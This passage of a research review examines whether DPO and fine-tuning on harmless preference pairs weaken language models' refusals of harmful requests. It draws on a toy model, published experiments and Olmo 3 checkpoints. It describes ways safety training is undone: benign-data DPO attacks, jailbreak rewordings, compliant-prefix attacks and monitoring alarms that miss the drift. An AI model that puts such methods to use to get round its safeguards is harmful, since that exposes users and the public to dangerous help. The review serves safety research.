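Song and colleagues show that if the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF-trained model from the reference is at most 2R/β. RLHF therefore needs the ratio to be bounded only for models within that distance, which is a much weaker requirement than DPO's. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence when natural logarithms are used). This is a loose limit, but DPO has none. Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on sampled answers to the DPO loss. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model,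 the divergence from the reference was 69.0 after DPO and 49.0 after HyPO.

Neither result helps with a harmful request that never occurs in training, because both concern unseen answers to prompts that the data contain. Song and colleagues' conditions apply only to prompts with a positive probability in the training distribution, and HyPO draws the prompts for its KL penalty from the preference dataset. Similarly, the KL penalty in an RLHF run without harmful prompts is not applied to the model's responses to harmful requests.

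Xu and colleagues point out that on-policy training has the practical advantage of being able to use prompts without labelled answers, whereas standard DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt. With on-policy training, a team could add harmful requests to the prompt pool, and the penalty would apply to the model's answers to them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers on a set of safety prompts. They show that if the model was already ideal on that set before fine-tuning, the loss of safety equals the KL divergence between the old and new models, averaged over those prompts. The divergence on the fine-tuning prompts does not enter the calculation and can be much smaller.

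### A toy model

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A model has a single decision to make, to refuse or to answer, and its log-odds of refusing are

log [P(refuse) / P(answer)] = b + w × h

where h is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The weight b is a general tendency to refuse, and w is the extra tendency when the prompt is harmful. At the start b = −3 and w = 6, so the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and about 5% of harmless ones.

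Every training pair has a harmless prompt, a chosen answer that helps and a rejected answer that refuses. Since h = 0 for all these prompts, the gradient on w is zero and training changes only b. The table shows what happens as b falls. The last two columns give the size of the gradient on b under cross-entropy on the chosen answers and under DPO with β = 0.1.

| b | Refuses harmless | Refuses harmful | KL, harmless | KL, harmful | Cross-entropy gradient | DPO gradient |
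|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 73% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| −7 | 0.1% | 27% | 0.04 | 1.66 | 0.001 | 0.040 |

During the move from −3 to −5, the refusal rate on harmful requests drops by 22 percentage points, but on the training prompts the move looks like a success. Over-refusal almost disappears, and the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.598. The chosen answers also become more likely, so there is no likelihood displacement.

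The KL divergence from the reference model (in nats) gives little warning. On harmless prompts it is 0.03, about a tenth of its value on harmful ones. It can never exceed 0.049 on harmless prompts, however far b falls, because the model refused so few of them to begin with. An alarm set at 0.05 would never go off, even if the model stopped refusing altogether. (Springer and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one. At b = −5 this gives 0.05 on harmless prompts and 0.17 on harmful ones.)

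A KL penalty on sampled answers would not stop the drift in this model. If the reward for answering a harmless prompt is 0.2 higher than for refusing it and β is 0.1, the best solution to the RLHF objective, which includes the penalty, has b = −3 − 0.2/0.1 = −5. At that value, the model refuses 73% of harmful requests.

The first-order formula also explains why the fall speeds up. At the start, the model is nearly certain to refuse a harmful request, so a small decrease in b lowers the log-probability of refusal by only 0.047 times that amount. By b = −5, the factor has risen to 0.27. Because refusal changes little at first, a test early in training could miss the problem.

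Cross-entropy on the chosen answers pushes b in the same direction as DPO. Its gradient equals the probability of refusing a harmless prompt, so it fades as those refusals disappear. DPO's gradient hardly fades, because with β = 0.1 a change of 2 in the log-odds raises the margin by only 0.2. With a step size of 1, DPO would bring b to −5 in about 42 steps and to −7 in about 89, while cross-entropy alone would take about 130 and 1,080 steps. DPO also has no natural stopping point here, because answering is preferred in every pair and so a lower b always gives a lower loss.

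Adding a cross-entropy term to DPO makes refusals of harmful requests weaken slightly faster when the chosen answers are all harmless, because the term's gradient points the same way as DPO's.

All of this depends mainly on the assumption that the pairs contrast answering with refusing. If both answers comply and one is simply better, the probability of deciding to answer is a factor in both answers' probabilities, so it cancels in the margin. In the toy model, the DPO term then does not change b, and with that term alone the model still refuses 95% of harmful requests. The cross-entropy term still lowers b, which weakens refusals, because the chosen answer's probability includes the probability of deciding to answer.

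Harmful and harmless prompts also share a weight completely in the toy model, which is close to a worst case. A real model has billions of weights and could learn to stop refusing harmless requests without changing how it responds to harmful ones. The 73% here is therefore not an estimate of how much a given DPO run weakens refusals, which has to be measured.

### Are real refusals so easy to move?

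Several lines of work suggest that refusals depend on a small part of a model's internals, which would make them easy to disturb by accident. But most of this evidence comes from SFT, and how well it applies to DPO varies.

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. They called this shallow safety alignment. An aligned model that is made to begin its answer to a harmful request with a compliant phrase will often go on to comply.

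Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Even a model without safety training tends to complete a refusal once its answer has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't". The later tokens of a refusal are therefore already likely, and a token with a probability close to 1 produces almost no gradient. The gradient is largest at the start of the answer, so training makes its changes there. The paper proves this for SFT on refusals and for DPO on pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer.

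The proof assumes that later tokens become nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues tested this with two Llama models on 256 harmful instructions and found that the next token's probability rises sharply after the first few positions but levels off at roughly 0.5. They say this supports a softer version of the assumption, which seems fair, since there are many ways to word a refusal.

Their result covers only DPO that teaches refusals. It does not analyse a later DPO stage on harmless pairs, but it suggests where such a stage could do damage. If a model chooses between refusing and complying in the first few tokens, the toy model's single decision is less artificial than it looks, and a modest change in how answers begin could be enough to reduce refusals. Training would push towards that change if the rejected answers open with an apology, but not if both answers in each pair open identically.

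At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations, and researchers can look for directions in the space of possible activations that correspond to a behaviour. Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal. Their result shows how concentrated refusal is in finished chat models, but it does not show that a DPO run on harmless pairs disturbs that direction.

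In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using as few as 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. For most of their Llama and Qwen models, the share of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests rose from almost none to well over half. They also read the activations at each layer as if they were the final ones, to see which tokens the model favoured at that point. After fine-tuning, the tendency to refuse still grew from layer to layer, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended higher.

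This suggests that the fine-tuned model has not forgotten what a harmful request is. The damage was also easy to repair. After a 100-example run, ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero. Starting the reply with an apology, with no further training, lowered the unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Both results fit the idea that the damage is largely in how the answer begins.

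Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. Guo, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause. But the model calculates its next token directly from that activation, so copying it was bound to restore most of the safe model's behaviour, wherever the change had begun.

The fine-tuning was also harsh enough to lower the original Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. The same 100 examples did far less harm with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. The unsafe rate after LoRA was 2.4%, down from 6.2% before fine-tuning. The learning rate for full fine-tuning was 50 times the one the same researchers used for DPO, so these results don't reliably predict what a DPO run with milder settings would do.

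### When the gradients do not overlap

Springer and colleagues argue that removing any overlap between the fine-tuning gradient and the directions that matter for safety is not enough to preserve refusals. Under the first-order formula, this defence should work because the inner product is zero.

They start from the same quantity as before, the KL divergence on safety prompts. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, it is approximately

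loss of safety ≈ ½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts respond to movement in each direction. (The first-order effects cancel in this average over all the model's answers, because some answers gain probability as others lose it, although any single refusal can still have a first-order change.) Only a few directions have a large effect. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, a model with n weights and d sensitive directions would have only about d/n of its squared movement in those directions. For billions of weights that is next to nothing, and harmless fine-tuning would almost never damage safety.

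The gradient determines how fine-tuning moves the weights, so the movement is not random. In the simpler of the two cases Springer and colleagues distinguish, the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. The distance the weights move along those directions then grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss of safety grows with t². The toy model is an example of this case because b affects both kinds of prompt from the first step.

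In the other case, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no overlap with the sensitive directions at the start. But as the weights move, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn the gradient towards those directions. Movement along them then grows with t² and the loss of safety with t⁴, so doubling the length of training would multiply the damage by 16, compared with 4 in the simpler case. A defence that checks for overlap only before training would miss the overlap that develops later.

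The t⁴ law is a lower bound for early training, and it holds only if the curvature turns the gradient that way. Springer and colleagues call the resulting damage inevitable under their conditions, but they did not measure the curvature condition in a real model because doing so would take too much computation. Their theory allows any sufficiently smooth loss, so it covers DPO in principle, but all their experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on text datasets.

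Those experiments give the theory mixed support. A judge model scored answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 mathematics problems raised the average from 1.11 to 1.38, and fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised it to 1.77. With LoRA, the average was 1.10 for both datasets, so there was no loss of safety for the theory to explain. A score based on the overlap between the weight change and the sensitive directions separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones after full fine-tuning, but it did not work well for LoRA.

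Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the role of overlap more directly. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient from training on harmful answers, then fine-tuned the original Llama model on the 100 least similar. The resulting model had an unsafe rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. A different ranking method gave 66.7%. For one of the three versions of the model, the supposedly safer examples chosen by that second method damaged safety more than random ones did. Overlap at the start seems to affect how severe the damage is, but not whether it happens. This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' second case, though the least similar examples may still have overlapped somewhat.

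One experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* used DPO to teach Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, after which the model gave no unsafe answers on the test set. The unsafe rate rose to 67.0% after SFT on 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after SFT on 5,000. Refusals learned through DPO were thus about as easy to undo as those learned through SFT, but in both cases the harmless training that undid them was SFT. Lu and colleagues measured a fall in refusals after DPO on helpfulness pairs, but none of the work on first tokens, refusal directions or curvature traces what happens inside a model during this kind of training.

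## How much does safety change in controlled experiments?

In published experiments, the change in safety after DPO ranges from a slight rise to a fall of more than 30 points on a 100-point score. Most of these experiments had harmful requests or unsafe answers in the preference data, so few show what happens without such material.

### Refusals can weaken without DPO

SFT on harmless data can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through public sets of everyday instructions, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions based on the developers' lists of prohibited uses, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

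| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt.)

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily reduce it further. Safety consistently fell more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other requests, so an average over all topics can hide a large change in one of them.

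These runs used only cross-entropy loss on the answers in the data. Refusals still weakened, so DPO's lack of a cross-entropy term cannot be the only reason models lose refusals in later training.

### DPO and SFT on the same tasks

If SFT on harmless data already weakens refusals, DPO might do no worse. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives while keeping the tasks, the model and most settings the same. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested:

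- SFT-style training with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.
- Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour in front of each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting, which rewrites half of the training prompts so that they openly ask for an undesirable behaviour. The hope is that the model will then not pick up that behaviour elsewhere.

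Most results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with LoRA on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity questions. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. At roughly 200 tokens per mathematics problem, that is about 125 to 4,000 problems. The researchers then took harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, reworded them in five standard ways meant to get round refusals, and had a classifier judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of unsafe answers to these prompts.

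Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the training objective made little difference up to 50,000 tokens. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the attack success rate had risen most steeply under SFT and DPO and was lowest under ORPO. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the rate was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the test problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

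The averages over all training budgets are less clear. The table gives them in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
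| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

On engineering, law and cybersecurity, the six objectives differ by less than the uncertainty in each figure. Only mathematics shows any separation, though the intervals for SFT and ORPO still overlap slightly. DPO and SFT are indistinguishable on all four tasks.

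The KL penalty has the highest average attack success rate on mathematics, clearly above SFT, yet Vennemeyer and colleagues list it among the objectives that limit the growth in attack success. These results are hard to reconcile, because if all six objectives began at about the same rate and the rate grew more slowly under the KL penalty than under SFT, the KL penalty's average should be lower than SFT's. The penalty may have been too weak to matter, since its coefficient was only 0.001. The published formula also subtracts the divergence from the loss, which is probably a misprint, since it would reward the model for moving away from the reference.

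The DPO runs were also unusual. The paper's formula defines the margin as the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, with no reference model. This may be shorthand, but if the code matches the formula, the method is not standard DPO. The paper's list of settings also gives no β for DPO. More importantly, the researchers included unsafe answers among the rejected ones to give DPO some information about safety. ORPO received the same kind of signal, but SFT did not. The comparison therefore does not test DPO on pairs without safety content, and ORPO's lower rate on mathematics could come from the unsafe rejected answers as well as from the SFT term in its loss.

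The averages also leave out the model's attack success rate before fine-tuning, so readers can use them to rank the objectives but not to tell how much each one reduced safety.

### Fourteen sets of preference pairs

The choice of preference data made a much larger difference in an earlier experiment. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from one SFT model, Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters, and ran DPO separately on 14 sets of preference pairs. Two of the sets are the same data, UltraFeedback, scored in different ways. Their safety score, where higher is better, averages results from ToxiGen, which checks for toxic statements about groups of people, and XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them.

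| Preference data | Pairs | Safety score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 91.8 | – |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | −33.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | −24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 89.5 | −2.3 |
| SHP-2 (Reddit posts) | 500,000 | 90.4 | −1.4 |
| PRM800k (mathematics) | 6,949 | 91.9 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 60,908 | 91.9 | +0.1 |
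| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | +1.3 |

The runs on the seven sets left out of the table all scored between 90.5 and 93.1. So 12 of the 14 runs ended within 2.3 points of their starting score, and only the two Chatbot Arena sets seriously reduced safety.

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put their own prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the problem is preferences that favour unsafe answers rather than a lack of safety prompts. Ivison and colleagues did not test this by removing the pairs in which the more toxic answer won and retraining.

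PRM800k contains only mathematics, so it comes closest to testing preference data with no safety content. Training on it did not change the safety score. One run on about 7,000 pairs is limited evidence, but the result fits the first-order analysis of DPO, since both answers in each pair attempt the problem.

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues report in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, that DPO training on harmless preference pairs can weaken refusals, even in models that customers fine-tune through a hosted service.

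Ivison and colleagues also trained models with PPO on five of the datasets. On the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, the safety score was 79.4 after PPO and 67.3 after DPO. PPO averaged 2.3 points higher across all five datasets, but 0.2 points lower when Chatbot Arena is excluded. This would be expected if the Arena prompts include harmful requests, because PPO's KL penalty would then cover the model's answers to them.

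Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three sizes of Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter Llama on about 100,000 pairs from the same source. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers, then with either DPO or PPO.

Some safety behaviours improved and others worsened. The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 40.3% with DPO and to 38.3% with PPO. Toxicity barely changed. Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% of test statements to over 80%, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25% on average. SFT accounted for most of both changes. Privacy leakage rose by 12%, mainly because of the preference stage. Li and colleagues measured leakage by telling the model personal information, asking it to keep this private and then asking for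 it.

They suggest that pairs about helpfulness make a model more likely to agree and comply. Since the data included harmlessness pairs, the experiment does not show the effect of leaving them out. It also provides little evidence about the loss of earlier safety training, because Pythia models have no such training. It is relevant because preference data can contain harmlessness pairs and still fail to protect a behaviour, such as privacy, that those pairs do not cover well.

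### When half the pairs teach refusal

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) included many harmful requests in their DPO data, with a refusal as the chosen answer. Refusals still fell in three of the four models they measured directly with the main version of their data.

They first trained each of these models with SFT on a mix of helpful answers and refusals, with refusals making up about 5% of the examples. They then ran DPO on 20,000 pairs. Half had harmful prompts, with a refusal chosen over a harmful answer. The other half had harmless prompts, with a helpful answer chosen over a refusal.

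The test used AraSafe, a set of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written Arabic prompts. The results give a separate refusal rate for each kind.

| Model | Harmless refused, before DPO | After | Harmful refused, before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
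| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

Both Qwen models refused less of everything, and Llama refused more of everything. ALLaM got the worst of it, losing about four points of refusal on harmful prompts with almost no reduction in over-refusal. (The paper's figure for a fifth model, Fanar, is an estimate based on the other four, so the table leaves it out.)

In the previous section's toy model, one general tendency to refuse affected the log-odds of refusing equally on harmless and harmful prompts. Qwen2.5 7B matched this almost exactly, with its log-odds of refusing falling by 0.37 on harmless prompts and 0.36 on harmful ones. ALLaM's fell by 0.01 and 0.48, so a change in one shared tendency cannot explain its results.

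Zbib and colleagues also trained the models on another version of the data, in which each harmless prompt came with two helpful answers. This partly tests whether needless refusals among the rejected answers weaken refusals of harmful requests. When the data files interleaved harmless and harmful pairs, refusal rates on harmful prompts were within one point of each other across the two versions for ALLaM and both Qwens, and Llama's rate was 1.7 points higher with the needless refusals. When the files listed the harmful pairs first, the gaps were larger for two models. With the needless refusals, ALLaM's rate was 3.4 points higher and Llama's about 6.5 points higher. The needless refusals did not lower any model's rate by more than about one point in any layout, so they seem to have done little extra damage here. But both versions also contained 10,000 pairs that taught refusal, which could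 have offset the effect.

It is unclear why refusals fell despite those 10,000 pairs. Likelihood displacement is one possible explanation, but checking it would require the log-probabilities of the chosen refusals before and after training.

Each DPO result comes from a single random seed. The fall for Qwen2.5 7B is 2.9 points, and sampling error alone is about 1.5 points either way on each figure. Some configurations were very unstable. In one Llama run with the other version of the data, over-refusal reached 74.8%, while two runs that differed only in the order of the data file gave 28% and 29%. The automatic judge agreed with human labels 88.7% of the time.

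A non-refusal is not always harmful. In a human check of 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, 25 gave harmful help, 9 mixed refusal with some help, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

### Safety training that outlasts helpfulness training

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found much less loss of safety behaviour than he had expected. He studied agents, which are models that use tools, such as a file system or a medical records database, to carry out tasks. He tested them on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's conduct.

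Most requests in this setting are legitimate but risky, so safety rarely means refusing. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A safe agent looks up the records or asks the user, while an unsafe one guesses. The evaluator scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

Plaut had planned to start with safe models and train them on helpfulness, but the four open models he chose (7 to 14 billion parameters) already behaved unsafely on these tasks. He therefore ran DPO on safety first and then on helpfulness, using the safety-trained model as the reference for the second stage. The training pairs came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks. He kept pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 on the quality being trained, safety or helpfulness. He tested the models on tasks not used in training.

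To measure how much safety survived, he defined persistence as

persistence = [safety(S then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)]

where S stands for safety training and H for helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than one trained on helpfulness alone.

The table averages his published scores over the four models and two evaluators, for β = 0.05.

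| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| H only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| S only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| S then H | 2.24 | 1.62 |

From these averages, persistence is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 0.84. Plaut averages the values for the individual models and also gets 84%, at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. When safety training came second, only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain remained. With a larger version of LoRA, safety persistence was 80% and 92%.

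The pull towards the reference model does not explain this on its own, because safety training involved the same kind of pull and still changed the models a great deal.

A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts this but says he has not ruled it out, and his scores give it some support. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22 for the original models, and it made Llama less helpful. The original models may have had little room to improve, but the safety-trained models had plenty, because safety training had lowered their helpfulness by 0.74 points. Helpfulness training restored only 0.14 points. Because it barely improved helpfulness, it was not a demanding test of whether safety survives further training.

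The result also varies with the evaluator. Models scored by Qwen 3 32B kept all of their safety gain, while those scored by GPT-5 mini kept about 72% at β = 0.05. Plaut always had one evaluator label the training pairs and the other score the finished model, which prevents a model from simply learning the quirks of the evaluator that scores it. The gap could therefore come from either the training pairs or the scoring.

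The other limits he names include the single benchmark, the small number of models, and the use of LoRA throughout because full fine-tuning did not fit on his hardware. The experiment is also limited as evidence about data without safety prompts, because the helpfulness pairs came from the same risky tasks as the safety pairs. The second stage therefore kept training the model on situations where safety mattered. Helpfulness and safety scores were also almost uncorrelated across the agents' attempts in his data, so choosing the more helpful attempt did not systematically reward unsafe conduct.

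### What could explain the disagreement?

The experiments differ in the kind of safety they measure, the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses, the amount of training and the starting model. Any of these differences could explain some of the disagreement between their results.

Part of the difference may come from what each experiment counts as safety. An agent that has learned to check a dose before changing it does so as part of the task, so helpfulness training may not affect that habit, whereas refusing conflicts more directly with helpfulness. Measures can also diverge within one experiment. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether their models endorsed manipulative or narcissistic statements. Endorsement increased at the largest budgets under SFT and DPO but did not change significantly under the KL penalty, which had the highest average attack success rate on mathematics.

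The evidence that the pairs matter is stronger. Ivison and colleagues used the same starting model and method for every dataset, and the change in safety ranged from −33.7 to +1.3 points. It is still uncertain which property of the pairs was responsible. An obvious candidate is how often the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, but they did not report this for each dataset. The Arabic experiment varied something similar and found little extra loss of refusals, but half of its pairs taught refusal, which complicates the result.

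The amount of training probably matters within a single run, since attack success rises more steeply at larger budgets, but it does not explain the differences between datasets. The 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score by 24.5 points, whereas 500,000 pairs from SHP-2 lowered it by only 1.4. Learning rates also vary widely, so two runs with the same number of examples can change the weights by very different amounts. For example, Zbib and colleagues' learning rate for DPO was one-fortieth of the rate Qi and colleagues used for SFT on Llama.

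Finally, models can respond differently to the same data. In the Arabic experiment, the same recipe lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 6.7 points in Qwen2.5 3B and raised them by 3.4 points in Llama. DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs left the safety score of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 unchanged, but Lu and colleagues found that refusals fell by 32.2 points after DPO on about the same number of pairs in a one-billion-parameter model. These two experiments used different safety tests, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting model. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence of that effect, because two versions of their model that differed in the last part of pretraining kept different shares of their refusals after the same DPO stage.

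A more direct test would start from one checkpoint that reliably refuses harmful requests and train it only on harmless prompts. The rejected responses would be needless refusals in one run and poorer helpful answers to the same prompts in another. None of these experiments makes that comparison.

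## What do the released checkpoints of open models show?

A few developers publish the checkpoint from every stage of training, so anyone can test the same model just before and just after DPO. Unlike most models in controlled experiments, these models went through complete training recipes with large amounts of data. But the data, the loss and the learning rate all change between stages, so comparing two checkpoints can show that safety changed during DPO, but not which of these caused the change.

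### Olmo 3's unsafe answers

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. Each checkpoint answered every request once, and a language model judged whether the answer gave real help with the harm.

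The table gives the unsafe rates for the base model and two branches trained from it, Instruct and Think. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. Think's rates cover only the final answer. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, calculated from each rate and the number of requests.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% (34.5–43.6) | 35.4% (32.8–38.2) |
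| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% (1.8–5.0) | 4.8% (3.7–6.2) |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% (3.5–7.8) | 8.9% (7.4–10.7) |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% (2.4–6.2) | 9.8% (8.2–11.6) |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% (6.6–12.0) | 13.8% (12.0–15.9) |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% (9.4–15.6) | 18.2% (16.1–20.4) |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% (5.4–10.4) | 15.3% (13.4–17.4) |

The unsafe rate rose during DPO in both branches and on both benchmarks. On AILuminate, it rose 4.1 points for Instruct and 4.4 for Think, with margins of error of about 2.0 and 2.9 points if the two checkpoints' answers are treated as independent samples. These rises are unlikely to be due to chance. On SORRY-Bench, it rose 2.3 and 3.2 points, with margins of about 2.6 and 4.1, so neither rise would be convincing alone. Pairing the answers by request, as Latif and colleagues did when they compared the two finished models, would probably narrow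 the margins.

A second run of the Instruct SFT checkpoint gave unsafe rates of 3.9% and 5.4% instead of 3.0% and 4.8%. With the second run as the baseline, the increases during DPO shrink to 1.4 and 3.5 points. SORRY-Bench's own judge classifies many more answers as compliant, but compliance with harmful requests also rose under it, from 14.2% to 24.9% for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think.

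This is a mild loss of safety compared with the 32.2-point fall in refusals that Lu and colleagues measured. SFT had lowered Instruct's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench by 36 points, and DPO then raised it by about two points. On AILuminate, however, the final Instruct model's unsafe rate is about twice the SFT checkpoint's.

### The developers' own scores

Ettinger and colleagues also published a safety score for each stage. Higher is safer, so the score should fall where the unsafe rate rises.

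| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

After DPO, the developers' safety score for the 7B Instruct model was almost unchanged and the score for the 7B Think model rose by 1.9 points, but both models gave more unsafe answers in tests by Latif and colleagues. A safety average can combine several behaviours, and if one of them is over-refusal, a model that complies more often can lose points on harmful requests and regain them on harmless ones. The two groups also used different prompts and judges, so the discrepancy may have more than one cause.

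The 32B Instruct model's safety score fell by 3.2 points during DPO. Over the same stage, its score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and from 74.4 to 86.6 on the MATH benchmark. A team that tracked only those two benchmarks would have seen large gains and missed the drop in safety.

### Did the DPO data contain safety prompts?

Olmo 3's DPO data did contain safety prompts, which made up 10.3% of the Instruct mix. The Think mix of 200,000 prompts drew 11,881 (5.9%) from three safety collections: 927 from CoCoNot, 5,338 from WildGuardMix and 5,616 from WildJailbreak. These are counts by source, so they exclude any harmful requests among the 40,701 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

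The rise in unsafe answers therefore can't be blamed on a complete absence of safety prompts. The share of such prompts doesn't explain much either. Instruct's mix had nearly twice Think's share, but its unsafe rate on AILuminate rose by almost as much. (The branches differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of adding more.)

How the developers chose the answers may matter more. In the Think mix, every chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen answers for topic and for mentions of other developers' models, but they describe no check that the chosen answer was the safer of the two. Some pairs may therefore have contained two refusals, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, or two harmful answers. Nobody has published how many of the 11,881 prompts fall into each group.

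Safety can also improve during a stage that has no safety category. Think's RL stage covered only mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, but the model's unsafe rate fell from 12.2% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench and from 18.2% to 15.3% on AILuminate. Instruct's RL stage also had no safety category, and that model's unsafe rate fell on SORRY-Bench but rose slightly on AILuminate.

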